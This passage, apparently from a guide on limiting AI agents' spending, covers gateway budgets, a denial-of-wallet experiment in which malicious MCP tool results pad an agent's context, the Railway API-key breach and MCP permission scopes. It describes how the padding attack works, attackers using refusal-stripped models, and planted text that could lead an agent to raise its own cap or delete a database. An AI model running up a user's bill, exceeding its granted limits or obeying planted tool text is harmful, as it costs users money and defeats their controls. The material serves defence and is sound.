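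LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits* describes the same reserve-and-commit cycle that Cycles uses. Before forwarding a request, the gateway estimates its maximum cost and reserves that amount. If too little of the budget remains, the gateway doesn't forward the request. After the response, the gateway replaces the reservation with the actual cost. If the two agents sharing $10 used the same virtual key, they would get the same protection without calling any budget tools.

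Because a reply's length isn't known in advance, the gateway reserves enough budget for the longest possible reply, using the maximum length set in the request or, if there is none, the model's own limit. At $25 per million text tokens, a request with no maximum set to a model that can write 64,000 tokens needs a reservation of $1.60 for the reply alone. A $10 budget could then hold only six such requests at once, even if each reply ended up costing 5 cents. Setting a maximum of 16,000 tokens would lower each reservation to 40 cents and make room for 25 requests, ignoring input costs.

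LiteLLM can also cap individual sessions of agents registered with it. One example limits a session to $5 and 25 model requests. LiteLLM requires a session identifier in each request, which takes some setup. The comparison with LiteLLM on the page for l6e's Python library is out of date, because it says that LiteLLM's budgets cover keys and users but not individual runs.

Other gateways, such as Anthropic's and Cloudflare's, count the cost only after the response, so spending can pass the limit, as it does with Claude Code's flag. In a sample log published by paprika-org for *agent-bill-guard*, a small proxy that developers run on their own machines, a single agent's session with a $5 cap stops at $5.14.

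A gateway also needs a working record of past spending. If LiteLLM runs without a database, its overall budget has no effect, and the only sign is a warning in the log at startup. Anthropic's gateway lets requests through if its database doesn't respond within two seconds, unless the administrator sets it to refuse them. Anthropic says this default keeps a database failure from stopping everyone's work. Refusing requests is safer for agents running unattended overnight. LiteLLM offers a similar setting.

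### What a gateway misses

A gateway can't count requests that don't pass through it. Claude Code uses *agent-bill-guard*'s proxy only because the developer has set an environment variable to the proxy's address. An agent with a shell could start another program without that variable. If the machine also holds a provider key or a subscription login, that program could send requests directly to the provider.

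A company can prevent this by keeping provider keys only on the gateway and blocking direct connections from developers' machines to model providers. Some products make this harder; bennettdixon, for example, found Cursor especially tricky to configure with a proxy. Speakeasy sells budget controls for several agents. According to its *Observe · Budgets*, these controls block Claude Code when a person exceeds their budget but only count spending in Codex and Cursor.

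Some requests pass through the gateway without an effective limit. LiteLLM skips budget checks for models with a price of zero, so an agent that has used up its budget can keep working by using a free model. For batch jobs, in which a program submits a file of many requests at once, LiteLLM can't calculate the full cost in advance. It records the cost when the job finishes, which may be too late to stop an expensive job.

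A larger gap is that a gateway doesn't record charges from outside services, such as a rented cloud machine or a CI job. The guide Agentic Software Engineering used to recommend gateways for monitoring coding agents but now prefers hooks, on the grounds that gateways don't capture MCP traffic or changes to local files. This is somewhat overstated, because the model's replies pass through the gateway and include its tool calls.

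The outside service is better placed to limit these charges. *Agent Keys Need Risk Budgets* (Crosley) recommends credentials that limit spending as well as permissions, and gives the example of Shuriken, a trading platform that lets users set hourly and daily caps on an agent's key. Shuriken checks each trade itself, so the caps apply even if the agent never consults a budget server and its model requests bypass the gateway.

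## An experiment on tools that run up an agent's bill

An outside service can raise a coding agent's model bill without charging anything. The host resends the conversation with every request, so a service that returns far more than the task needs makes the rest of the session more expensive.

In a denial-of-wallet attack, an attacker deliberately runs up a victim's bill at little cost to themselves. The term comes from cloud computing, where customers pay each time their programs run, so an attacker can increase the bill by using those programs too often. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the attack on agents that call tools.

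In the experiment's scenario, the user has already connected a remote service and gives the agent an ordinary task that needs it. The attacker controls what the service returns, but not the task or the host's settings. The results are correctly formatted and look relevant, but they contain padding and encourage the agent to fetch more. Unlike someone who steals a model key, the attacker never holds a credential. A narrow access token doesn't help, because the agent makes only calls that the user has allowed.

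*Overthinking Loops in Agents* (2026), an earlier paper, studied a similar attack that requires the user to install a malicious MCP server. It reports that the tools drew agents into repetitive loops that multiplied their text token use by up to 142.4.

Zhang and colleagues don't estimate how common their attack is or explain why anyone would carry it out, given that the attacker doesn't receive the money the victim loses. But a legitimate service that returns too much data has the same effect on the bill, and is probably a more common problem. A user on Cursor's forum found that tool results made up about 34% of the input in ordinary sessions (*What do your attached MCP servers actually cost you in tokens*).

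### What one retained result costs

If a tool result holds *r* text tokens and the host keeps it for *n* later requests, it adds

*r* × *n*

text tokens to the billed input. A result of 50,000 text tokens kept for 40 requests adds 2 million. That costs $10 at $5 per million, or $1 at a cached price of $0.50.

Rereading cached text has since become cheaper. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported a 75% price cut that came with Claude Fable 5.1. The table uses newer prices from Anthropic's *Pricing*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and includes Claude Opus 5 for comparison.

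| Model | Input price per million | Cached price per million | Cost of 2 million, uncached | Cost of 2 million, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $0.50 | $10 | $1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $0.20 | $8 | $0.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $16 | $0.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $16 | $0.80 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $4 | $0.20 |

The cached figures are slightly too low because they leave out the cost of writing the result to the cache on the first of the forty requests. Including that write brings the Opus 5.5 total to 64 cents. Cache misses affect the cost much more. With Fable 5.2, reading the result costs 40 times as much when a request misses the cache.

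An attack would normally involve more than one result. If every round trip adds another result, the total number of tokens grows quadratically, as in the formula for long runs in the first section. The service can influence both the size of each result and the number of requests. In the earlier example, ten requests with additions of 2,000 text tokens came to 190,000 tokens. Twenty requests with additions of 10,000 would come to 2.1 million, eleven times as many.

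Zhang and colleagues tested the basic mechanism in eight sessions with a model labelled gpt-5.5. When the service added about 400 text tokens of padding to its first result only, the next three requests were 404, 407 and 404 text tokens longer than in a clean session. When it padded every result, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214. The excess disappeared when the host removed the padding, and the agent completed the task in all eight sessions.

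### What the main experiment measured

The main experiment covered 243 sessions with six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3, Nemotron and Qwen 3. The researchers ran the sessions in their own test program instead of a commercial agent such as Claude Code or Cursor, and these models are well behind the ones coding agents use now. The results therefore show that the attack can work, but not how much it would cost a Claude Code user.

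The researchers tried six variants of the attack. Some enlarge the conversation, one spreads the exchange over several tools, and one gets the model to write long replies. The researchers could calculate the cost at list prices for 69 attack sessions and nine harmless ones.

| Sessions | Average cost | Highest cost | Sessions above $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | $0.014 | $0.025 | 0 of 9 |
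| Attack | $0.820 | $3.404 | 51 of 69 |

On average, the attack sessions cost nearly sixty times as much as the harmless ones. But the harmless sessions used a different task, and these figures ignore discounts for cached text. The researchers ran a fairer comparison in which every session had four steps and cached text counted at its lower price. Two variants raised the cost by between 19% and 31%, while a third made no difference with one provider and lowered the cost by 12% with the other.

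The largest losses therefore seem to depend on keeping the session going. In the main experiment, input growth had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of round trips. Llama 3.3 was fairly resistant to the simplest variant because all nine of its sessions ended within two round trips.

In the paper's most striking result, one session's total input reached 14,293 times the size of its first request. The ratio is so high partly because the first requests were small. Even the harmless sessions had median ratios of about 24 to 55 in five of the six model families. Claude Code sent almost 32,000 text tokens with its first request in the one-cent test, so a session like that would need more than 450 million input tokens to reach the same ratio.

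### Keeping, deleting or compressing old results

To find out how much of the cost came from retained history, the researchers ran the same tasks with three rules for old results. Under the first rule, the host kept every result in full. Under the second, it deleted old results and left only a note of where each came from. Under the third, a fixed program replaced them with short summaries, without another model request. Testing each rule on 12 tasks, with two types of tool result and two model providers, took 144 sessions.

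| Extra cost of keeping results in full | Mistral | Groq |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with deleting them | 35.9% | 22.3% |
| Compared with compressing them | 30.0% | 21.2% |

This comparison is much better evidence of cause than the main experiment, because the rule for old results was the only deliberate difference. The amounts were only around a hundredth of a cent per session, because each task had just three tool steps and short results.

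Deleting old results saved money, but on tasks that depended on those results, the agent succeeded in only 2 of 12 cases with each provider. Compressing the results instead let it succeed in 10 cases with one provider and 11 with the other.

Compression may work less well for coding. The test tasks involved operations such as adding numbers or taking a majority vote, so a simple program could pick out the relevant facts. A coding agent often needs the exact text of a file to edit it.

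Removing a result late can also cost more than keeping it, because the provider can no longer use its cache for the text that follows. Suppose a 50,000-token result sits at the start of a 200,000-token conversation with Opus 5.5. If the host removes it, the provider must reprocess the other 150,000 tokens, which costs 75 cents. Each later request then saves only one cent. Shortening the result before it enters the conversation is better.

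Claude Code users can already do this in some cases. Anthropic suggests a hook that reduces a 10,000-line log to its error messages, or a subagent that reads long output and returns only a summary. The user still pays for the subagent to read the full output, but not for keeping it in the main conversation.

### Four limits in the host

Zhang and colleagues propose four checks, D1 to D4, that the host makes before sending each new model request. They tested each check at three settings.

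| Check | What it limits | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Text tokens per session / per request | 20,000 / 8,000 | 50,000 / 20,000 | 200,000 / 100,000 |
| D2 | Growth between requests, in text tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| D3 | Consecutive round trips / total tool calls | 3 / 10 | 5 / 15 | 10 / 30 |
| D4 | Cost per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

D1 limits how much text the model reads. In a replay of recorded sessions, a fixed ceiling of 20,000 text tokens stopped all six attack variants and interrupted none of the 1,050 harmless sessions. However, it acted only after about a quarter of the attack's cost had been incurred, compared with a twentieth for a version of D2. The moderate setting is also far too low for a coding agent, because Claude Code's first request in the one-cent test would have exceeded it before the agent did any work.

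D2 stops a session when one request is much longer than the one before. It also compares the growth with the size of the first request, which makes it sensitive in sessions that start small. D2 was the first check to catch most attacks, usually by the second round trip. Without it, the other checks let through 4.2 to 14.7 times as much of the cost for five of the six variants.

At the moderate setting, D2 interrupted only 2 of the 1,050 harmless sessions. But those sessions used simulated tool results and lasted at most eight round trips. Anthropic estimates that a large documentation page contains about 25,000 tokens, so fetching one would trigger D2 at this setting.

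D3 limits the number of steps, which helps against attacks that grow too slowly for D2 to detect. The original version interrupted all sixty of the longer harmless tasks (8 to 12 steps each) that the researchers tried. They then changed D3 to let a long sequence continue unless the conversation was growing abnormally. The new version interrupted none of the sixty, and the four checks together still stopped every recorded attack.

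D4 is a hard cap on spending. It also covers long replies, which can be expensive even when the input grows slowly. Like Claude Code's budget flag, it can overshoot. In sequences designed to test the limits, the highest cost was 10.5 cents, against a cap of 10.

Together, the checks stopped all 41 recorded attacks at all three settings, but recorded attacks can't adapt to the defence, which weakens this evidence. In live tests, the checks stopped 23 of 25 attacks, and a provider's limit on message size stopped the other two. In a separate test using MCP's software kit, the checks stopped all ten attacks and let all twenty harmless tasks finish. Those tasks had only four steps, which is short for coding work.

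### Who should limit what returns to the model

The researchers reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's Python software kit, which developers use to build servers and clients. The maintainers closed the report and replied that the host is responsible for limiting how tool results return to the model, and that the kit doesn't put results back into the model's context.

The maintainers are right about where the cost arises. The kit passes messages between programs, while the host determines what the next model request contains and has access to the user's task and budget. Zhang and colleagues also assign the final decision to the host, and cite the reply in support. Model Context Protocol's security policy does accept reports of resource exhaustion if an attacker can reach the affected kit code through a remote connection, but here the kit's code doesn't cause the repeated charges.

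The kit could still help by offering an optional size limit in the client, which runs inside the host. MCP recommends that clients check structured results against a declared format, but a result of almost any length can pass that check. A size limit would catch a single oversized result but not a long series of moderate ones, which the host would have to add up. A limit in the server would help when a legitimate service returns too much, but an attacker who controls the service could remove it.

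The researchers also reported the problem to LangChain and LlamaIndex, which make frameworks for building agents, and those reports are still under review. These two would have a harder time making the maintainers' argument, because an agent framework often does assemble the model's next request.

Who is responsible also affects how to interpret the paper's scan for safeguards. The researchers searched 3,830 public repositories containing MCP servers or connection code and confirmed a safeguard in 71, or 1.9%. But they had typically collected only one file from each repository. When they read all the code in 95 randomly chosen repositories, they found safeguards in 17, or 17.9%. Only one of those 17 limited cost, and none had all four types of protection.

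These figures suggest that users can't rely on MCP servers to limit costs. They are weak evidence of how exposed users are overall, because the scan didn't examine hosts, some of which, such as Claude Code, have their own limits.

### When the budget runs out

*MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, recommends quotas against attacks that trap agents in costly loops. A quota limits how much the victim can lose, but an attacker who uses up the quota also stops the work. With Opus 5.5, a 50,000-token tool result costs 20 cents per request if it isn't cached, so it would exhaust a $5 cap in 25 requests even if the rest of the session were free.

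A cap that is too low can also stop ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues tested D4 alone on 24 harmless tasks of ten steps each. With a fixed cap of 10 cents, the agent completed only 13 tasks. D4 stopped nine others, each after nine of the ten steps. When the host could raise the cap to 13 cents and then 16 cents after confirming progress, the agent completed 22 tasks.

| Cap | Tasks completed | Average cost per session | Cost per completed task |
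|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at $0.10 | 13 of 24 | $0.099 | $0.18 |
| Up to $0.16 with progress | 22 of 24 | $0.113 | $0.12 |

The looser cap increased spending but made each completed task about a third cheaper. The researchers acknowledge that the higher limit itself may explain the improvement, since they didn't test a fixed cap of 16 cents. Tying extra money to progress still limits losses during an attack, because a session that makes no progress stops at the lower limit. The host has to verify progress itself, because a malicious tool could falsely report it. For a coding agent, the host could require certain tests to pass, provided the agent can't edit them.

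A cap's scope determines how much work stops when it is reached. According to Anthropic, when a developer reaches a cap on its gateway, the gateway blocks their requests until the period ends or an administrator raises the cap. One bad session could therefore stop far more than one task, unless a smaller cap on each run ends the session first.

Raising the cap won't solve the problem if the same service keeps returning too much output, so the user needs to find the cause. On subscription plans, Claude Code shows how much recent usage came from each MCP server. It used to count every request after the first call to a server, which overstated the server's share. Since version 2.1.222, it has counted only requests that used one of the server's results. This is more accurate for most servers, but it appears to leave out the cost of resending an old result with later requests. The /context command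 may be more useful here because it shows what is taking up space in the conversation.

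## The Railway breach and stolen AI keys

A thief with a copied key bypasses any limit the host enforces. In October 2026 an attacker stole AI keys (API keys for paid model use) from Railway, a cloud company that builds and runs applications for developers. Whoever used the keys ran up about $740,000 in charges.

Railway's customers store AI keys as environment variables so that their applications can send requests to model providers. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Incident Report*, Railway's own account of the attack, that the attacker was specifically after these keys. They believe the buyers of the stolen keys wanted them for distillation, training a model on the output of a better one.

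The attacker decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. According to EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026), investigators couldn't identify which values the attacker had recovered.

### From one build to customers' keys

Railway's build servers turn customers' code into running applications. At the time, builds from several customers shared a virtual machine, and software kept them apart. At 07:28 UTC on 20 October, the attacker used an unknown flaw to read files outside their own build. One file held a credential that the build servers used to log in to other Railway systems.

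The attacker used this credential to read the records of 353 builds, according to Antipov (2026), in *$740 тыс. за чужие ИИ-запросы*. Some of those records contained customers' secrets. The attacker also downloaded Railway's own source code, which showed how its internal services were connected.

An alert about unusual requests reached a Railway engineer at 13:58, six and a half hours after the break-in. Railway replaced the credential at 17:28, but it didn't yet know that the attacker had the source code. The attacker then found a second way in through a mistake in Railway's cloud settings for OIDC, a standard that lets one service confirm a program's identity to another. This gave the attacker temporary credentials for Railway's infrastructure, which they used to reach a management server and the information needed to decrypt customers' variables.

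Between 04:42 and 07:14 UTC on 21 October, the attacker sent requests to Railway's key management service, targeting AI keys first. Encryption didn't protect the variables because the attacker could use the same service that Railway used to decrypt them. Railway removed the attacker at 09:24. Cooper and colleagues call the fight "a contest of agent speed", in which the attacker used AI agents running on models with their refusals removed.

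### A credential that the wrong service accepted

Railway meant the build credential to allow only the work needed to complete a build, such as uploading the finished application. But Temporal, the program Railway used to schedule builds, accepted it as a trusted client. This let the attacker read other customers' build records, access that no build needed.

A service that receives a credential has to check whether it is genuine and whether it permits the request. Temporal appears to have checked only that it was genuine. Railway intended the credential only for build work, but nothing in Temporal enforced that restriction. Other systems did better, since Cooper and colleagues report that the attacker first tried the credential in several places and failed.

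The build records also contained GitHub access tokens, each of which could only read a single repository. GitHub itself enforces that limit, so a thief with one of these tokens can read one customer's code but can't change it or open anyone else's. The build credential had no comparable limit on which builds it could access.

The credential also allowed too much access even where the check worked as intended. To speed up builds, Railway let the credential fetch saved copies of repositories. One of those copies contained Railway's own source code, because the company ran some of its services on its own platform. A separate credential for each build, valid only for that build's files, would have kept the source code out of reach. Railway has since restricted which services the build servers can contact and moved builds to separate, temporary virtual machines.

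### Who paid the $740,000

Railway asked the AI providers for refunds and promised to cover whatever they refused, according to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*. The answers differed by provider. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reported that OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models for developers, declined to refund the charges.

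OpenRouter's terms support that refusal. Since August 2026, they have made users liable for all charges under their credentials unless OpenRouter's breach of the terms directly caused the charges, according to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which tracks changes to such documents. A customer who stored an OpenRouter key at Railway was therefore liable for charges from a theft that neither the customer nor OpenRouter caused, and depended on Railway's promise.

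Such a promise depends on the company's ability to keep it. OECD's *Zeabur Cloud Platform Breach Exposes AI Service API Keys, Causes User Losses* (2026) records a similar theft at Zeabur, another hosting company, whose founder also promised compensation. Zeabur disclosed a security incident in October and is now shutting down because of it.

A loss of $740,000 spread evenly over 100,000 workspaces would be $7.40 each. The real losses were probably much more concentrated, because not every workspace holds an AI key and a thief can use one working key heavily. If the average loss on an abused key was $2,000, for example, 370 keys would account for the whole sum.

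The AI charges also don't include other possible losses. The attacker obtained access tokens that linked 1,852 users' Railway accounts to services such as GitHub, although Railway revoked them and found no sign that anyone had used them to enter Railway accounts. According to an unconfirmed claim on social media, a thief used keys stored at Railway to take about $371,000 in cryptocurrency. A cap on AI spending would not have prevented such a theft.

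### How thieves test and resell keys

Railway was one of at least nine AI developer platforms that disclosed incidents in October, according to *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026), written for the security company Wiz. Another was OpenCode, which makes a coding agent. Its breach may have exposed the provider keys of 1.4% of its users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that vendors had disclosed twenty more related incidents by 23 November.

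Read and McCarthy traced two company keys stolen in one of these breaches. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone tested each key with a single request. For the next few days the keys received only 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently from someone checking that they still worked. On the fourth day the thief tried one of them on models from many companies, then sent about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. About 90% succeeded. The traffic ended when the key's owner or provider dealt with the theft.

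The owner could have prevented nearly all the loss by replacing the key during the quiet period, which lasted several days. But a spending alert would probably not have gone off then, because a hundred short requests cost very little. Requests from an unfamiliar address would have been a better warning sign.

Stolen keys also have a market. In August 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described resellers known as transfer stations, which offer access to leading models at a fraction of the usual price, often through Chinese-language marketplaces such as Taobao. Customers, many of them developers looking for cheap access, buy credits and send requests through a gateway that rotates among real provider keys.

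A single thief may have little use for hundreds of thousands of requests, but a reseller's customers can use a key around the clock. Unit 42 describes exposed credentials that thieves connected to a transfer station within minutes, running up nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone contained the theft. Unit 42 advertises Palo Alto Networks' gateway and other products against this kind of theft alongside its findings, but the amount is plausible given the $740,000 that Railway reported.

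### A $200 limit and ten hours without one

If a provider enforces a $200 monthly limit on a key, even a thief who ignores every setting in the owner's agent can spend no more that month than what remains of the $200, plus the cost of any requests the provider hasn't yet counted.

Without a limit, the loss is the number of requests multiplied by their average cost. The key that Read and McCarthy traced handled about 24,000 successful requests an hour, or 240,000 in ten hours. The table applies that rate to two assumed request sizes, at the earlier Opus prices of $5 per million text tokens read and $25 per million written.

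| | Short requests | Long requests |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens read and written | 2,000 and 500 | 20,000 and 2,000 |
| Cost of one request | $0.0225 | $0.15 |
| Loss in ten hours without a cap | $5,400 | $36,000 |
| Time to use up $200 | 22 minutes | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Loss with a $200 cap, if the count runs ten minutes late | $290 | $800 |

Even if the count is slow, the cap prevents at least about 95% of the loss. Ten hours is a realistic period because Railway published its first notice about sixteen hours after the attacker began decrypting variables.

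A monthly limit also resets. If a thief took a key with a $200 limit on 21 October and the owner didn't replace it until mid-November, the thief could spend up to $200 in each month, or $400 in all. And the limit protects each owner separately, so 3,700 stolen keys with the same limit could still produce $740,000 in charges.

Rate limits are a weaker substitute. The company-wide limit of 4 million text tokens a minute described earlier would let a thief spend $12,000 in ten hours. In the case Read and McCarthy describe, the key's permissions let the thief spread requests across the cloud provider's regions, so rate limits blocked only about 6% of them. A key restricted to one region and to the models the application used would have slowed the thief.

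### Alerts, and the cost of stopping

If reaching $200 in the example only triggers an email, and the owner sleeps for eight hours after it arrives, the thief can spend another $4,320 on short requests or $28,800 on long ones. According to Unit 42, many providers don't limit use by default and bill at the end of a cycle, so the owner may not learn of the theft until the charges are very large.

With an enforced limit, a thief who uses up the $200 also stops the owner's application. If the limit applies to each key, a new key gets the application running again. If it applies to a whole workspace, as with Anthropic's monthly limits, a new key won't work until an administrator raises the limit or the month ends. An early alert can give the owner time to replace the key before the thief reaches the limit.

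Replacing the key isn't always simple either. In Railway's first notice, *Security Disclosure*, Cooper (2026) asked all customers to replace every secret they stored on Railway. The company had also asked AI providers to revoke the keys. But Railway had paused deployments, so customers couldn't release new versions of their applications, and restoring builds for everyone took about 26 more hours. Some customers may have had to choose between leaving a stolen key active and taking their own application offline. A $200 spending cap would have made waiting a day much less risky.

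### Who can raise the cap

A spending cap limits a thief only if the stolen credential can't change it. An ordinary model key can usually send requests but not change billing settings, so its cap stays in place after a theft. An administrator's login can change those settings, and Unit 42 reports that attackers use stolen privileged accounts to remove billing limits, turn off usage alerts and logging, and create new keys.

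An attacker who can create new keys can get around per-key limits without changing them. For example, ten new keys with a $200 limit each would allow $2,000 of spending. A limit on the whole account would prevent this, provided the same login can't raise that limit. On Cursor's older Teams plans, any member can change the spending limit by default, so a thief wouldn't need an administrator's login to raise it.

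The same condition applies to gateways. A LiteLLM gateway issues virtual keys with budgets, and its administrator's key can change those budgets. LiteLLM's examples use "sk-1234" as the administrator's key. Wiz found that 294 of 3,074 gateways exposed to the internet accepted it, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026). Access to these gateways also exposed the real provider keys, which a thief could use directly, outside the gateway's budgets.

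Coding agents make this separation harder. If the developer's machine holds an administrator's login for the model provider or gateway, planted text could lead the agent to raise its own limit with that login. It is safer to keep the login on a machine where no agent runs and give the agent only a capped key.

Unit 42 also recommends reviewing which accounts can adjust limits, accepting requests only from known networks, and replacing long-lived keys with short-term credentials. A credential that expired after an hour would have been useless to the thief who waited four days. But if the application obtains each new credential with a permanent secret stored beside its other variables, an attacker who reads those variables can also obtain new credentials.

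## Permission scopes in MCP: the specification and what servers do

An access token can have limited scopes as well as a short lifetime. MCP has a procedure, based on the OAuth standard, for giving an agent such a token. The agent can start with few permissions and request more when a task needs them. But the procedure covers only remote servers, and many of those use a fixed key or no credential at all.

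### From a refused request to an access token

Suppose a coding agent needs to read a design document through a remote MCP server. The client inside the host has to get an access token from an authorization server, which logs the user in and issues the token. The company behind the MCP server may run the authorization server itself or use a separate login provider.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, part of the specification of 28 July 2026, sets out these steps:

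1. The client sends a request without a token. The MCP server refuses it with the web error code 401 and names the scope the request needs, in this case files:read. The refusal also tells the client how to find the authorization server.
2. The client identifies itself to the authorization server, preferably by giving a web address where its maker publishes its details.
3. The client opens a login page in the user's browser. Its request names the scope and, in a field called "resource", the address of the MCP server.
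4. The user logs in and approves the request.
5. The authorization server sends a one-time code back through the browser, and the client exchanges it for an access token. The client must also present a secret it generated before step 3, so that someone who intercepts the code can't use it.
6. The client repeats the original request with the token. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, names this server as its intended recipient and carries the right scope, then runs the tool.

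When the server names the scope in step 1, it supports least privilege because the client doesn't have to guess what to request. If the server leaves the scope out, the client should request every scope on the server's published list. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this by arguing that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes matter, so the user and the authorization server should decide.

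That relies heavily on the user reading the approval page. The same guide warns that users turn down requests that list too many scopes, and it lists publishing every possible scope as a common mistake. If a server makes that mistake and also leaves the required scope out of its refusal, an agent that only needs to read one document will also request permission to delete all of them.

MCP leaves each service to define its own scopes, so a token's permissions can be only as narrow as the service allows. Railway and GitHub, for example, divide up their permissions differently.

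### When the agent asks to write

After reading the document, the agent tries to correct an error in it. The token doesn't allow this, so the server refuses with a different code, 403, and names the missing scope, files:write. The client then repeats the authorization steps and retries the request. The specification calls this the step-up authorization flow.

| What the agent does | Server's answer | Scopes the client requests | Scopes on the token afterwards |
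|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to read a document without a token | 401, needs files:read | files:read | files:read |
| Reads the document | Success | None | files:read |
| Tries to save a correction | 403, needs files:write | files:read and files:write | files:read and files:write |
| Reads thirty more documents | Success | None | files:read and files:write |

The client requests the old scope together with the new one. If *R* is the set of scopes it has requested so far and *C* is the set named in the latest refusal, it requests the union *R* ∪ *C*. After *n* such refusals, the client has requested

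*R*₀ ∪ *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂ ∪ … ∪ *C*ₙ.

This set can only grow. In the example, the agent needed to write once, but it keeps write access while it reads thirty more documents, any of which could contain planted text.

The rule exists because replacing the old scope with the new one didn't work. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes testing a server with one of MCP's official software kits, which handled scopes this way. When the client requested permission to write, it got a token that could no longer read. When it then requested permission to read, it lost permission to write, so the browser kept opening for another approval.

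Under the specification at the time, servers were expected to repeat the scopes a client already had. Soormally argued that the server should name only the scopes the current operation needs and the client should keep track of the rest. The July 2026 version takes this approach, and WorkOS, a login software vendor, lists the clarification among that version's changes.

The specification recommends that clients accumulate scopes but doesn't require it, so a more careful client could keep its read-only token and use the broader one for a single call. The specification doesn't describe how to do this. It does recommend short-lived access tokens, but an authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which lets the client get new access tokens without asking the user again. Write permission can then outlast the task by days.

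A client may also request a scope again after the user has refused it. A client following the step-up instructions includes the scopes it previously requested, whether or not the user granted them. If the user refuses files:write and the agent later needs calendar access, the client will request files:write again along with the calendar scope.

How quickly permissions build up also depends on the server. *Security Best Practices* allows a server to request only the scope an operation needs, to add related scopes, or to add any the client is likely to need soon. It recommends adding related scopes because this interrupts the user less often. But a server that treats deleting as related to writing would then request both scopes when the agent only needs to write.

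### Approval of a scope and approval of a call

The user approves a type of action, which the agent can then repeat for as long as the permission lasts. WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a tool to delete a production database. The user granted the necessary scope three hours earlier, so the token is still valid and the call goes ahead. Nothing in the flow checks whether the user is still at the keyboard or knows about the deletion.

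Another OAuth standard, RFC 9470, lets a service require a recent login before it carries out a request, but MCP hasn't adopted it. WorkOS calls this a defensible choice to keep the protocol simple, but argues that the omission matters more for agents than for ordinary web applications because agents run unsupervised for long periods.

A request for a new scope might not involve a person. Under the specification, the authorization server interacts with the user only "if necessary", and some authorization servers skip the approval page for a client the user has approved before. A program that acts on its own behalf, such as a scheduled job, has no user to approve the request.

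The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but it doesn't require any particular way of asking. The host decides how and when to ask, and may not ask the user about most calls, as in Claude Code's auto mode.

MCP lets a server add its own check by pausing a tool call and sending the user to a web page, where they can log in again and confirm the action. WorkOS recommends tying each approval to the user, a recent login and the exact inputs of the call, and accepting it only once. With these limits, an agent that gets approval to delete a test database can't use that approval to delete the production one. WorkOS sells software for this kind of check, but the reasoning applies to any implementation.

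### Why a server must not pass on a token

An MCP server often has to call another service to do its work. In the example, a storage company might hold the design documents. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from forwarding the client's token to that company, although this would be the simplest approach. The server must instead use a separate token issued by the storage company, and it must reject any token it receives that was meant for a different service.

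Suppose the user has also connected a calendar server, and a thief steals the token for it. If the document server checks only that a token is genuine, the thief can use the calendar token to read the documents. Railway's scheduling program seems to have had a similar flaw, since it accepted a credential meant for build work.

Forwarding also requires a token that the storage company accepts directly, so anyone who holds the token can bypass the MCP server and any rate limits or checks the server applies. The storage company's logs may also attribute forwarded requests to the wrong program, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

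The "resource" field in step 3 is meant to prevent such misuse by tying each token to one server. Clients must always send it, but not every authorization server supports it. If a token doesn't name its intended recipient, the MCP server must verify in another way that the token was meant for that server, or reject the token.

Separate tokens can carry different permissions. The client's token might allow only reading, while the MCP server's own token for the storage company also allows writing and deleting. The storage company receives only the server's token, so the read-only limit holds only if the MCP server's code enforces it on every call. A flaw in that code could give the agent the server's full access.

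### Local servers

The Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional. Under its specification, local servers should take credentials from their environment instead of following the OAuth procedure. This is simple to set up, and the Airtable server described earlier does it with its API key.

The disadvantage is that the user usually chooses the permissions once, when creating the key. A local server has no standard way to start with a read-only key and request a broader one later. A server with a full-access key in an environment variable complies with the specification, even if it only needs to read data. The outside service can still enforce limits on the key, but the user has to set them there.

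OAuth scopes don't affect a local server's access to the machine. To limit that access, *Security Best Practices* recommends that hosts run local servers in a sandbox with little access by default.

In an early study, *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) searched the source code of 2,562 MCP applications from a public directory for functions that reach sensitive resources.

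| Type of function | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | 1,438 | 56% |
| System functions, such as starting other programs | 1,237 | 48% |
| File access | 613 | 24% |
| Direct memory access | 25 | 1% |

The researchers didn't run the applications, and the counts don't show whether an application needed a function or misused it. For example, a server that connects an agent to GitHub needs network access. The study is also from July 2025, so it covers a much earlier set of servers than those in use now.

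Li and colleagues' figures don't support their further conclusion that less popular applications use more risky functions. The paper reports 1,837 function calls in applications with at most ten stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) and far fewer in more popular groups. But the totals for all the groups add up to exactly 2,562, the number of applications studied, so they appear to count applications instead of calls. On that reading, 45% of the least popular group used system functions, compared with 93% of applications with more than 1,000 stars. Popular projects may be more likely to use these functions because they have more code, but popularity is not a sign that a server needs few permissions.

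### Authentication on remote servers

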